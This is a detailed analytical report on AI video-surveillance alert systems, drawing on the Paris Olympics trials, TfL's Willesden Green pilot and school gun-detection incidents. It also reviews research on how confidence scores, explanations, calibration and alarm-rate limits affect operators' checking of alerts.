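|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | Overcrowding | 401 | 359 | 55 actions for all four types |
| | Wrong way | 21 | 21 | Included above |
| | Fire | 7 | 4 | Included above |
| | Crowd movement | 2 | 2 | Included above |
| SNCF, six events | Forbidden zone | 893 | 660 | 6 interventions |
| | Abandoned object | 629 | 206 | 1 intervention |
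| | Overcrowding | 30 | No total given | None |
| RATP, Olympics | Forbidden zone | 1,546 | 1,222 | 11 passed to control room |
| | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 2 passed to control room |
| | Overcrowding | 346 | 305 | 1 passed to control room |
| Cannes, film festival | All types | 37,194 | No total given | None |

SNCF sent someone to the scene after seven of its 1,552 alerts, or about one in 220. The Paris police command room took some kind of action after 55 alerts, but the committee credits the software with only one police intervention in the whole trial, after an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. The police gave no figures for intrusion alerts, so their figures exclude the one use that led to an intervention.

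RATP says the software led directly to 62 operational interventions. According to the committee, these were cases that the operators handling alerts passed to the control room for a further check, and only a few led anyone to intervene. Twenty-one of the 62 came from the Olympics and Paralympics.

SNCF's own figures also don't support its claim that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. It counted 102 correct alerts about abandoned objects and five about overcrowding in that period, plus 660 correct intrusion alerts across all six events. Even if all 660 came during the Olympics, the total would be 767, or 78%. The true share was probably lower, because some of the intrusions must have happened at the other five events.

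A few interventions can still be worth having. At the Gare du Nord, an alert led an operator to a person on the Eurostar tracks who had gone under the front of a train. Police arrested the person further along. SNCF points out that an accident there could have disrupted trains between Paris and London for hours. Its seven interventions cost about €34,000 each, not counting staff time, which would be cheap if one of them had saved a life. But nobody knows how many of the seven incidents would have ended badly without intervention, or whether staff would have noticed them anyway.

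The users mainly attribute the low numbers to the police, soldiers and volunteers who filled Paris during the Games and could see most problems for themselves. This explanation is quite plausible. At the Yves-du-Manoir stadium, one camera covered a side entrance that police officers were already guarding. SNCF kept the software out of the stations near the Stade de France because those stations had so many staff, and out of others where nobody could have reached the scene in time.

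The software was most useful between these extremes. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue, the police used it to monitor a large closed area across the river where they had no permanent patrols. Officers on bicycles could get there fairly quickly, and a drone could check an alert before they arrived.

Between the Games and the end of December, the Paris police used the software at 11 more events, but the committee records no further intervention by them. If the number of police were the whole explanation, one might expect more interventions at these events. This is only weak evidence against the users' explanation, since the later events were also special occasions with police present.

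### Which uses worked

Detecting people in forbidden zones was the clearest success. About three-quarters of these alerts were correct at SNCF and nearly four-fifths at RATP, and they led to most of the interventions. The committee found that results were excellent when the camera was low and the lighting good. At Vaires-sur-Marne, however, wind in the branches, animals and insects triggered false alerts. SNCF's software at first did not reliably detect where a train ended, so it reported passengers getting on and off as intruders on the track. It also worked much less well at night, when most trespassing on the railway happens.

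Wrong-way detection was accurate in the small police sample, and a single step in the wrong direction could trigger an alert. But at the marathon from Nice to Cannes, the algorithm had the directions reversed, and the supplier fixed it only after the race. An operator might have spotted this quickly, because the algorithm would have treated almost every runner as going the wrong way, but a less obvious mistake in the settings could go unnoticed for much longer.

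Overcrowding alerts were about 90% correct but rarely needed, partly because crowds gather where staff already are. SNCF thought the alerts would be more useful for managing passenger flows, which the law did not allow, than for security.

There is too little evidence to say much about how well the software detects crowd movements. The Paris police and the government's Olympic delegation both list this among the uses that performed well, but the police had only two crowd-movement alerts during the Paralympics, SNCF identified two in total, and RATP had one, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF found that the software could mistake people calmly walking in the same direction for a crowd movement.

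The transport companies most want to detect abandoned objects. SNCF sets up a security perimeter around some 14,000 objects a year, and it has 20 minutes after finding one to investigate, including looking for the owner. An early alert could help because the owner is probably still in the station. But two-thirds of SNCF's 629 alerts about objects were false, and only one led to an intervention, in which staff closed off an area and brought in a dog team.

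Fire and fall detection failed. The software mistook car lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise for fires. The Paris police tried fall detection while setting up the cameras but gave up because the software confused people with any object of similar size. In Cannes, it once reported the pavement as a person on the ground. Wintics says everyone knew about these limits when the ministry signed the contract. The ministry thought the use was worth testing anyway.

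During 23 days of preparation before the Games, 34% of SNCF's alerts were correct, compared with 56% to 58% at the six events. Careful camera setup probably explains much of the improvement, because the software could not learn from SNCF's cameras. A different mix of alerts could also have contributed.

### How far staff trusted it

RATP and SNCF staff liked the software, and almost all those whom the committee met wanted to keep it. Five of SNCF's six video operators said the same in an internal survey. One SNCF operator told the committee that the false alerts weren't a nuisance because their cause was always clear, but others found it hard to work out the cause from the video.

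The Paris police had more mixed opinions. One officer called the software "maybe the future, not the present". Officers had to use three interfaces and type each alert into a spreadsheet. They wanted alerts to make a sound so that nobody had to keep watching the screen.

In Cannes, the software sent an alert every 30 seconds on average during the film festival, with one officer on duty to deal with them. SNCF received about 28 alerts a day from up to 300 cameras, and its existing staff could handle them. The Cannes officers called the first trial discouraging. They were much happier after the later trials, when they had fewer alerts, better-placed cameras and a workstation that let them do other work at the same time.

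These opinions help show whether people would be willing to use the software, but they are weaker evidence of whether operators trusted it the right amount. All of SNCF's authorised staff were volunteers, and no organisation reported how often its operators wrongly accepted or dismissed an alert. An operator can like a system because it makes a dull shift easier, without checking its alerts especially well.

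### Two readings of the same results

The users drew optimistic conclusions. The Paris police called the software a great step forward. RATP said that detecting abandoned objects could soon become fundamental to its work, even though 78% of its abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics were false. The Olympic delegation wanted to develop the technology further and saw a use for it at the 2030 Winter Games, which will have large unfenced mountain areas.

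The committee described the number of interventions as extremely small and left the software's future to politicians. It argued that counting interventions misses some of the software's value, since an operator can prevent an incident by checking an alert early. But it said the trial could not support any general judgement on AI in video surveillance, because it had covered only certain events and very few products. In April 2024, before the software's first live use, a French Senate report had asked for a full assessment before the system became permanent.

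The committee's caution is reasonable, especially since the trial barely measured missed events, but it need not apply to every use. For example, the results provide enough evidence to justify dropping this software's fire and fall detection, and a decent case for further tests on railway tracks and large closed sites.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, told committee members before the Games that the technology was of almost no use and that the Olympics were a pretext for introducing it. The group feared that each step would make the next one easier, leading eventually to facial and emotion recognition. It also asked the committee not to judge the system on technical performance alone.

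The low number of interventions supports the first part of this criticism, though "negligible" seems too strong for the railway. Users' later requests also give some support to the fear of expansion. SNCF operators wanted automatic searches for people in real time, a RATP employee wanted to find illegal street vendors, and Cannes wanted to follow number plates. These were only wishes, and the law allowed none of these uses, but they suggest that a system that leads to few interventions can still create demand for a more intrusive one.

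### Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) had tried a similar idea two years earlier, but its staff could see one or more pictures of the incident with each alert. From October 2022 to September 2023, TfL ran software on the existing cameras at Willesden Green, an Underground station on the Jubilee line. According to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, the station's supervisors received the alerts and pictures on a computer or tablet and could mark each alert as invalid, valid with action required or valid with no action needed.

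The software generated more than 44,000 alerts. It recorded about 25,000 of these without sending them to anyone, mostly because they concerned fare evasion. TfL had agreed with the unions not to send those to station staff because they might have led to fights with passengers. More than 19,000 alerts went to supervisors in real time, an average of 55 a day.

Supervisors acknowledged just over 60% of the alerts they received, so they may have left more than 7,000 without a response. They acknowledged only 36% of alerts about passengers' safety, such as those for someone standing beyond the yellow line or sitting on a bench for a long time. TfL had designed some of these alerts around behaviour seen before suicide attempts. Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days later, and TfL then set the system to acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour.

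That setting lowered the average response time, although nobody responded faster. It also made "acknowledged" in the log less informative, because an alert could be marked that way whether or not anyone had looked at the picture.

Alarm fatigue may explain some of the missing responses, but there are other possible reasons. Using the system was voluntary, supervisors who seldom worked at the station forgot their passwords, and a few people didn't want to use it. Supervisors could also make announcements about the yellow line without using the tablet, and TfL says such announcements increased hugely during the trial.

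The known errors were similar to the French ones. The software could not tell an adult's e-scooter from a child's scooter, and it reported parents and children going through a ticket gate together as fare evaders. It correctly detected train drivers walking through the gates at the end of the platform, but nobody needed those alerts. It also detected litter very well, but staff found this so annoying that TfL switched litter detection off.

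TfL did more than the French organisations to look for missed events. It staged incidents before starting each type of alert and watched recordings to find fare evaders the software had missed. After it retrained the software on those misses, fare evasion alerts rose sharply, which suggests the earlier version had missed many people. However, TfL counted acknowledged alerts and did not report the overall share that were correct, so its results can't show whether sending pictures made verification more accurate. The counts also include alerts from the staged incidents.

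A lack of alerts could mean the system was broken. Early on, it was offline for several days because the SIM card in its router had reached its data limit. A supervisor relying on the system during that time would have received no alerts and had no reason to suspect a problem. TfL afterwards produced regular reports on whether each camera was working.

The trial's purpose also changed. At first TfL blurred every face. It later unblurred the faces of suspected fare evaders to find repeat offenders, although the trial ended before staff had built a case against anyone. This is a small example of the expansion that La Quadrature du Net worried about in France.

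After Willesden Green, TfL was looking in early 2025 for places to try software that alerts control centre staff to people on the tracks, and it hoped to start in the second half of the year, according to ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms*.

### Detecting guns

Taking ten minutes to check an abandoned bag may cause a delay, but someone with a gun can kill several people in that time, so it is tempting to send police before anyone has finished checking a gun alert. A false gun alert is also more dangerous than most false alerts, because the responding officers will expect to meet an armed person.

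Cannes was the only place in the French trial to test gun detection. Wintics had decided not to offer it because its software wasn't good enough. At the film festival, the Videtics software missed some of the guns police officers carried, especially those held close to the body. By the Christmas market, the town had chosen cameras mounted lower and improved the settings, and the software detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol. It also detected toy guns, and it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons.

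Officers went to the scene of only one alert in all the Cannes trials, at the market's funfair, where they found a blunt samurai sword that someone had won as a prize. An operator probably could not have ruled out a real weapon from the picture, so sending officers was sensible. The committee also noted that the software can detect only visible guns and that police would have to arrive very quickly to prevent a shooting.

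At Willesden Green, a police firearms officer carried a handgun and a machete around the closed station, and TfL was pleased with how well the software detected them. The software recorded six weapon alerts in total but no real incidents, so the alerts presumably came from these tests. Staff could also raise their arms to call for help without a radio. The software sent 66 alerts for raised arms during the trial, though nobody reported any violence against staff.

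#### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating crisps. The school's gun detection software, made by Omnilert, flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Allen later said he had been holding the crisp packet with both hands and one finger out.

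Omnilert says its reviewers looked at the image and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. The safety team saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert. But the school's principal, who had also received the alert, missed the cancellation. She reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who asked the local precinct for help. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched Allen, and found no weapon.

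Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had worked as intended, because the software had flagged a possible threat and people had quickly checked it. The school superintendent also defended the system. The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Local politicians called for a review of the procedures. The main accounts all come from organisations involved in the incident, although they broadly agree on the order of events.

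The safety team correctly rejected the alert before the police arrived, so Omnilert's defence is true of that check. But it describes the whole process poorly, because the process was surely meant to stop armed officers from confronting a boy with a crisp packet. If Omnilert's account is right, its own reviewers had also let the false alert through before the safety team caught it.

The most important mistake was failing to pass on the cancellation. Two people had received the alert, and one could dismiss it without stopping the other from acting. RATP's two-stage check in Paris made this less likely, because control room staff heard only about alerts that had passed the first check. A school may reasonably want to alert several people at once about a gun to save time, but then they must all also receive and notice any cancellation.

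#### Antioch High School

Nine months earlier, the same company's software had missed a real gun. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed a 16-year-old girl, Josselin Corea Escalante, in the cafeteria. He wounded another student and then killed himself. The software sent no alert about his gun, although it later sent one when armed police officers arrived.

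The school district and Omnilert both said that the gun had not been clearly visible to the cameras. Omnilert did not consider this a failure of the software to recognise a gun. An engineer would address poor visibility by moving the cameras and a recognition failure by retraining the model. Either way, the system missed the event, and human checking could not have helped because there was no alert to check.

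These two cases became news because they went badly wrong, so they don't show how often the software sends false alerts or misses guns. A school could learn more about its own risk of a missed gun by having a police officer carry an unloaded one past each camera when the building is empty, as TfL did at Willesden Green. The officer should keep the gun partly hidden on some walks, since both Cannes and Antioch suggest the software is most likely to miss it then.

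## Do confidence scores and explanations help people verify alerts?

Confidence scores seem to make surveillance work easier, but there is little evidence that they help operators catch wrong alerts. Seeing what triggered the alert is probably more useful. At Kenwood High School, for example, the safety team cancelled a gun alert once it saw there was no gun. Explanations of the software's reasoning have had mixed results. In a 2026 experiment, they made people more accurate overall but also more likely to abandon a correct answer when the software was wrong.

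### Confidence and layout on surveillance screens

In *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013) tested whether showing operators the software's confidence makes their job easier. They built a prototype that imitated automatic surveillance software and gave different levels of confidence information. People used it for detection and tracking on footage that Hodgetts and colleagues describe as existing, unscripted CCTV. Dadashi's team measured workload, reliance on the system and performance on a second task, which indicates how much attention people had to spare.

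When the confidence information was reliable, people had a lower workload and more spare attention. *Automatic Components of Integrated CCTV Surveillance Systems* (Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore, 2009) had already reported the fall in workload. In that experiment, more accurate software had no detectable effect on workload. This suggests that a control room could reduce its operators' workload without buying a better detector, although accuracy may still make some difference.

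A lower workload doesn't mean better decisions, though. The work would get easier whether operators used the scores to concentrate on doubtful alerts or stopped checking the high-confidence ones. The chemical-plant experiments suggest that people check more when they have less else to do, so a lower workload could improve verification if operators use the spare attention to check alerts.

Another approach changes where the alerts appear. In an ordinary system with 16 videos on a wall, red boxes can appear anywhere, and an operator dismissing a false alert in one corner may miss a real event in another. Nguyen, Feng and Liu (2015), in *Hotspot*, tested a display that copies every video with a detection into a small area in the middle of the screen. The originals stay in their usual places around it, so the operator can still follow a person from one camera to the next. Detections often flicker,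 for instance when somebody walks behind a pillar, so each copy stays for two seconds after the detection ends and gradually dims.

Fourteen people from a university campus, none with surveillance experience, looked for a dropped bag, a trespasser or a man in a black suit and hat in simulated videos. The researchers excluded two who clicked on the wrong videos about 21% of the time. The other 12 detected 56% of the important events with Hotspot and 48% with red boxes on the ordinary video wall, and they did worse without any boxes.

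People caught significantly more events with Hotspot than with the ordinary boxes in only one of four scenarios (86% versus 68%). Nguyen and colleagues think Hotspot helped there because so many detections were false. But the share of false detections was almost the same in another scenario (27 of 66, compared with 12 of 30), where the difference between Hotspot and the ordinary boxes could have been chance. That second scenario had 42 important events in two minutes instead of 18, so people may have had too little time to benefit from Hotspot's better layout.

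Hotspot doesn't display a score, and it mainly helps operators notice more of the alerts. That would be useful in a control room with a wall of screens, but less so for an operator who has already opened the right camera and is trying to decide whether a dark shape is a suitcase.

### What an outline adds, and what it can hide

Airport X-ray screening offers better evidence on outlines. Some scanners detect material that might be explosive and draw a frame around it, and the screener decides whether the bag needs a further check. Researchers call the frame a direct cue. With an indirect cue, the screener learns that the bag may contain something but not where. SNCF's operators similarly learned only the camera, the time and the type of event.

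In *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018) tested both kinds of cue with X-ray images of luggage. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) cite that experiment as evidence that direct cues can improve the combined performance of person and machine. But they also tested what happens when the frame is in the wrong place.

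Researchers tested 112 professional screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. Each screener had up to 15 seconds per image to look for bombs, guns and knives in 534 images of bags. For every group, the alarm caught 75% of the bombs and wrongly marked something in 7% of the other bags. These false alarms were all on harmless bags in one group, all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image in another, and on a mixture of the two in a third.

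Screeners missed more knives when the frame marked something harmless in the same bag. The alarm was not meant to find knives, and the researchers had warned the screeners that a frame could be in the wrong place. The frame still seems to have drawn their attention away from the rest of the bag. In an earlier experiment by Goh and colleagues, students benefited from correct frames but missed most of the knives when the frame was misplaced.

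These findings give some support to SNCF's worry that marking the image would influence its operators. A box around a suitcase could distract an operator from somebody climbing down to the track in the same picture. However, all three groups in the 2025 experiment saw frames, so the experiment can't show whether screeners would have done better with an alarm and no frame.

An outline also doesn't seem to prevent the cry-wolf effect. *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2019) tested 118 screeners with three explosives detectors of differing reliability or with none. Frequent false alarms made the screeners less willing to act on an alarm, particularly when looking for explosive material without the other parts of a bomb. Precision was the best predictor of how often they acted on alarms, and they seemed to match their response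 rate to it, especially for difficult targets.

This may be because a frame helps only when people can recognise what is inside it. A block of explosive can look like an ordinary object on an X-ray, but nearly everyone can recognise a puddle. A frame might therefore still protect operators' confidence in abandoned-bag alerts.

Airports can also avoid the difficult judgement. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* that airports should consider sending every bag with an alarm straight to a second inspection, without asking the screener to judge the alarm on screen. This is feasible because the bag is already at the checkpoint and somebody can open it. A railway station would have to send a team to every alert, which would be impractical if only one in a hundred is relevant. Sending a team to every gun alert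 would also lead to more encounters like the one at Kenwood.

### Evidence about the scene and explanations of the software

Outlines, video clips and watchlist photographs are evidence about what the camera saw, while heat maps, lists of features and written reasons explain how the software reached its answer. If a puddle triggers an abandoned-bag alert, an outline around the puddle makes the mistake obvious. A heat map might show that the dark, rounded edge raised the score, but a suitcase could produce the same map. A list reading "dark, stationary, nobody nearby" would also fit both a puddle and a suitcase.

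Advocates of explanations argue that operators can't tell when to distrust an alert if they don't know what it is based on. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) provides some support for this. Twelve computer security analysts and 12 graduate students judged whether simulated security alerts were real. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the software's confidence, and 71% of the time with a short written reason. Accuracy was 78% with a statement of what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats. The best display, at 82%, showed a confidence bar and let people open the written reason.

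The statements about what would have changed the result were also the most tiring to use. In video surveillance, such a statement might be "no alert if anybody had stood within two metres of the bag". An operator would learn the rule from it and have something to look for in the recording.

Rajhans had no group that saw alerts without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much better explanations are than a bare alert. Each person judged only four alerts with each display, and Rajhans says the results are preliminary. Rajhans also works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. Even in this experiment, novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically.

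People often like explanations. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants checked sleep recordings in which software had marked arousals (brief disturbances of sleep). All of them said explanations helped them check the recordings, and they rated their confidence at 9.1 with explanations and 7.8 without. One participant worked 1.5 times faster and said this was because they could rely on the software to have marked everything important. This is slightly worrying because it suggests they searched less for arousals the software had missed. Another participant said the explanations prompted second thoughts, which could mean more careful checking or more deference to the software.

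Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld are more sceptical and argue that an explanation helps only if it lets the person check the answer. If an alert comes with the explanation "the owner left by the north stairs at 12:14", the operator can check the footage from those stairs. The explanation "the object resembles abandoned luggage" gives the operator nothing new to check, even if it accurately describes the software's reasoning.

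In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues had 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience use software that predicted where crimes would occur. Participants had almost no way to check the predictions, which came with written explanations, visual explanations, both or neither. Having both increased the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions, and no version helped participants judge when to trust the software.

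Only about three of the 12 officers were assigned to each of the four versions, so the results for officers are weak. The general result still fits Fok and Weld's argument, because nobody can tell from a map whether a burglary will happen there tomorrow. An operator can check an alert about a bag on a platform by looking at the platform.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in decision-making tasks. Checking an alert is that kind of task. But since the comparison was with the better of the two, an operator with software could still do much better than an operator without it.

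### Explanations for drone alerts

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, ran an experiment that shows how an explanation can help and harm at once. The "intrusions" were cyber-attacks on drone networks, so participants checked network traffic and flight data rather than video. All 57 participants had some experience of AI or machine learning. Each judged the same 20 alerts, of which the software got 14 right and six wrong.

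One group of 19 saw only the software's verdict. A second could open a dashboard of charts showing how much each measurement had contributed to the verdict and what would have changed it. The third could ask a chatbot, which answered in sentences based on the same explanations. People gave one answer before using their display and another afterwards.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
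|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Corrected their own mistake when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own correct answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation greatly improved accuracy, by about 1.0 standard deviation for the dashboard and 0.8 for the chatbot (calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). But anyone who agreed with the software every time would have been right on 70% of the alerts. The explanations mostly brought people up to that level, and only the dashboard group did noticeably better.

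The effect on people who started with the right answer is more worrying. When the software was wrong, people who saw only its verdict kept their correct answer more than half the time, while those with the chatbot nearly always gave it up. This difference was about 1.2 standard deviations. The dashboard reduced it by about 0.6. The explanations therefore weakened the human check on the software's mistakes, which it exists mainly to catch.

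The chatbot and the dashboard used the same explanations, so the difference probably came from the presentation. Participants rated the chatbot as slightly more useful, but it didn't make them more accurate than the dashboard did. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers made the advice easier to accept and the uncertainty harder to notice. The dashboard's charts may have kept people's attention on the data.

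The size of the effect on reliance is less certain than the published statistics suggest. The statistics for agreement and self-reliance seem too large for a study of 57 people whose results varied so much, perhaps because the researchers counted several results from each person separately. The accuracy statistics are consistent with a sample of 57.

It is also unclear how much of this would happen with video. A participant who doubted the chatbot had to go back to unfamiliar measurements, whereas a surveillance operator can often look at the picture. The danger is probably greatest when the picture is dark, blurred or no longer available, because the operator then has to rely mostly on the explanation.

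### What a score of 0.9 means

Many operators would probably read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the alert is correct. That is true only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of alerts with that score are correct. Raw scores often aren't calibrated. A raw score may reflect how closely the image fits the training examples, which may have contained far more abandoned bags than an ordinary platform does.

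Suppose a station records 600 abandoned-bag alerts and then finds out which were correct. For simplicity, the software uses only three possible confidence scores.

| Raw score | Alerts | Correct | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 6 | 2% |

The raw scores, read as probabilities, imply 380 correct alerts (90 + 140 + 150), but only 56 were correct. Calibration replaces each raw score with the share of correct alerts at that score. Real scores vary continuously, so engineers fit a curve to estimate that share. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses two common methods for computer security alerts. One fits an S-shaped curve, and the other a series of steps that never go down as the raw score rises.

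A calibrated score can help an operator decide which alerts to check. If missing a real event is ten times as bad as responding to a false alert, the operator should respond when the probability that the alert is real is at least 1/11, or about 9%. At this station, the operator should check the alerts with raw scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and could leave the rest. An operator who took the raw scores literally would check all 600 alerts. At 30 seconds each, checking the lowest-scoring group would take two and a half hours and find six bags.

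Chowdhury and Tanvir use the same 9% threshold in a simulation. They compare it with a hypothetical analyst who sees uncalibrated scores and acts only on those of at least 70%, and find that this analyst misses many more attacks. The comparison doesn't show how much calibration helps, because lowering the threshold from 70% to 9% would catch more attacks even without calibration. No real analysts took part, so the simulation also can't show how people would use the scores.

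Calibration also doesn't make the software better at telling bags from puddles. If the software gave each of the 600 alerts a score of 9%, the scores would be almost perfectly calibrated (56 of 600 is 9.3%) but useless for deciding which to check first. The raw scores in the table are much too high, but they still rank the alerts in a useful order.

A score that is calibrated at one station can be wrong at another. If abandoned bags were a third as common at the second station but the software raised just as many false alerts, the 100 alerts with a score of 0.9 would become 80, of which 10 would be correct and 70 false. Their calibrated score should be 12.5% instead of 30%. Each station would therefore need its own records of scores and outcomes, and would have to recalibrate after heavy rain, a camera move or a change in the crowd. If operators had wrongly recorded puddles as bags, the calibration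 would include their mistakes.

Even a perfectly calibrated score, like an overall error rate, can't show whether a particular alert is correct. That may be why a score can help people organise their work without making them much better at judging individual cases. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, people who saw the similarity score were no more accurate than those who saw only "match" or "mismatch".

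### Alerts that describe the scene in words

Some cameras now send alerts as sentences instead of labels or scores. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a report by a Wall Street Journal journalist, describes how Kristi Buckley was at work in Houston when her home security camera's app sent her an alert that a neighbour's house was on fire. She hurried out of the office into a hallway, played the video, and saw that the app had mistaken the brake lights of the neighbour's car for flames.

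The same camera can correctly identify a blue jay or describe a man in a white shirt walking beside a particular model of Ford, which makes it harder to anticipate that it will mistake a brake light for a fire. The detail in a description is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Another owner received an alert about a dark-coloured bear walking across a paved area, but the animal was a raccoon. A third owner's camera reported a "brown bear" when she was sweeping outside in brown sportswear.

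These stories don't show how often the descriptions are wrong. Wyze, which makes Buckley's camera, says they are usually accurate, and Ring says they may occasionally be imprecise, but the article gives no error rate for either. Wyze has more than 13 million users. If even one million of them each received ten descriptions a day and 99.9% were correct, 10,000 would still be wrong every day.

"The house is on fire" gives a conclusion without the evidence for it. "Bright red light beside the house" would have been accurate, and Buckley might have thought of a car before she left her desk. The wording could matter more in a control room, where an operator may pass the alert on before looking at the video. A colleague who hears "fire" over the radio can't tell that the alert was based on a red glow on a dark street.

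Buckley discovered the mistake as soon as she saw the clip. It was easy to understand and gave her the kind of evidence that participants in the drone experiment lacked. A wrong description is much less harmful if the video opens alongside it, although someone who has read the description and expects flames may take longer to recognise brake lights.

A description can also mislead by leaving something out, and then the reader may never open the clip. William Dickey tested the camera at his home in Maine by standing on the porch in a horror-film clown mask. The alert accurately described a person standing on the porch and looking around, but it didn't mention the mask. Similarly, a station operator who read that a person was standing on the platform might move on without learning that the person was beyond the yellow line.

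## How should the work of checking alerts be designed?

A clear picture helps only if the operator has time to look at it and knows what to do next. Both depend on how the organisation sets up the job, including how many alerts reach each person, which ones come first and whether anyone finds out when a check was wrong. The usual approach to such problems is human-centred design, in which designers study the work, involve the people who do it, test the design with them and revise it.

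### Studying the job first

ISO 9241-210, the international standard on human-centred design of interactive systems, describes this cycle, and the ISO 11064 series applies similar principles to control centres. *Human factors requirements in the design of CCTV systems*, a 2018 working draft of a standard for surveillance rooms, draws on both families of standards. Under the draft, the design team should include user representatives and analyse the operators' tasks in normal operation, emergencies and partial shutdowns.

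The draft standard distinguishes scanning pictures for anything unusual from work that begins with a signal, such as an alert. A control room that buys video analytics usually has to respond to alerts as well as scan pictures. According to the draft, automated detection may not reduce workload if it is unreliable or sends too many false alarms.

Craig Donald, a human factors specialist who advises on CCTV, goes further in SecuritySA's *Enhancing control room effectiveness* (2021), arguing that the more human verification a tool needs, the less it is worth. This is too strong as a general rule, since a slow check is worthwhile if it finds somebody on a railway track. But his main worry is that checks will be added to a control room already under pressure, which is consistent with the experiments in which one extra task made people stop checking.

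A study of the job should also include people outside the control room. At the NRJ Music Awards in Cannes, poor coordination with the organisers led to badly placed alert zones, according to the Comité d'évaluation. The town now wants to involve organisers earlier, so that the police and the supplier know where the barriers and tents will be.

Cannes revised its design after the film festival. The town and its supplier chose better cameras, raised the threshold, and gave officers a window for recording alerts and a page for reporting faults. A national police officer who knew the area also joined the project. Staff found the later trials much better, but nobody can tell which change helped most because so many things changed at once and the later events had shorter hours.

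CPNI's *Human factors in CCTV control rooms*, a guide from the UK's official security advisers, also gives managers practical advice on workload, automation, shifts, alarms and training. It includes checklists for outside assessors, according to Professional Security (2014). Some advice in this field has little evidence behind it, though, and *HF Guidelines for the design of CCTV systems* acknowledges this about some of its own recommendations.

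### A field study at Quebec City airport

*Gaze-aware support for security surveillance* (Marois, Lafond and Tremblay, 2026) describes how a tool called Scantracker was taken from the laboratory into the control room at Quebec City airport, where operators watch 60 cameras on a video wall while answering calls and writing reports. Scantracker runs on a headset that tracks the wearer's eyes and can display notices over their view of the room. It points out neglected cameras, warns operators who have looked at one camera for too long and suggests a break when their vigilance seems to be falling. It doesn't analyse the video, so it doesn't alert operators to events.

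The researchers grouped ten volunteer operators by shift rather than at random. Six worked as usual and four wore the headset. They completed 25 sessions of about an hour each and filled in a questionnaire after every session. Headset users could turn off any type of notice.

Both groups reported similarly low workloads. Operators without the headset rated their own performance higher, at 9.4 out of 10 compared with 6.2, but the statistical evidence for a difference was very weak. On average, headset users rated the usefulness of the neglected-camera notices at 4.0 out of 10, the vigilance notices at 3.6, and the notices about looking at one camera too long at 2.3. Participants in an earlier laboratory study had given the same three types average ratings between 5.0 and 7.0.

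The operators' comments are more informative than their ratings. One said the notices were a useful reminder to look at the cameras during computer work. Another found it harder to concentrate on clerical tasks because they were waiting for the next notice. The headset opened a menu whenever it detected the wearer's hands, and one operator accidentally switched off the neglected-camera notices while typing. The researchers might have missed this problem in a laboratory study that didn't include report writing.

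Marois and colleagues suggest giving reminders only when an operator is busy with another task, or only for important cameras. They also think Scantracker has potential, but the airport study couldn't show whether it helps operators detect more incidents. In an earlier simulation, search times were shorter but detection did not improve. The airport study therefore supports testing tools in real control rooms more than it supports buying Scantracker.

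### A limit on alerts for each operator

Refineries and chemical plants have struggled with excessive alarms for decades, and their guidance includes numerical limits. The figures usually quoted from EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, and ISA-18.2, an American standard, are similar. An operator should be able to handle an average of one alarm every ten minutes comfortably, and about two every ten minutes is the most a person can manage over a long period. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is called an alarm flood.

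At the Cannes film festival, the lone officer on duty received an average of about 20 alerts every ten minutes over 13 days, which is twice the flood level and ten times the manageable rate. SNCF's 28 alerts a day and Willesden Green's 55 were well below the manageable rate. Yet supervisors at Willesden Green failed to acknowledge almost 40% of theirs, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that staff who are also running a station will respond.

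These limits come from process plants, where an alarm should mean that the operator needs to act. A video alert may need only a glance, or it may start a long search for a missing bag. A control room can set a more suitable limit by working out how much time its operators have. The draft standard recommends planning for work to fill 75% of working time, and 100% only for limited periods such as emergencies.

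Seventy-five percent of an eight-hour shift is six hours. If radio calls, reports and ordinary camera checks take four of those hours, two remain for alerts. If each alert takes two minutes to check and record, the operator can handle 60 per shift, an average of 1.25 every ten minutes. If a better display cut the time to one minute, the same operator could handle 120 per shift.

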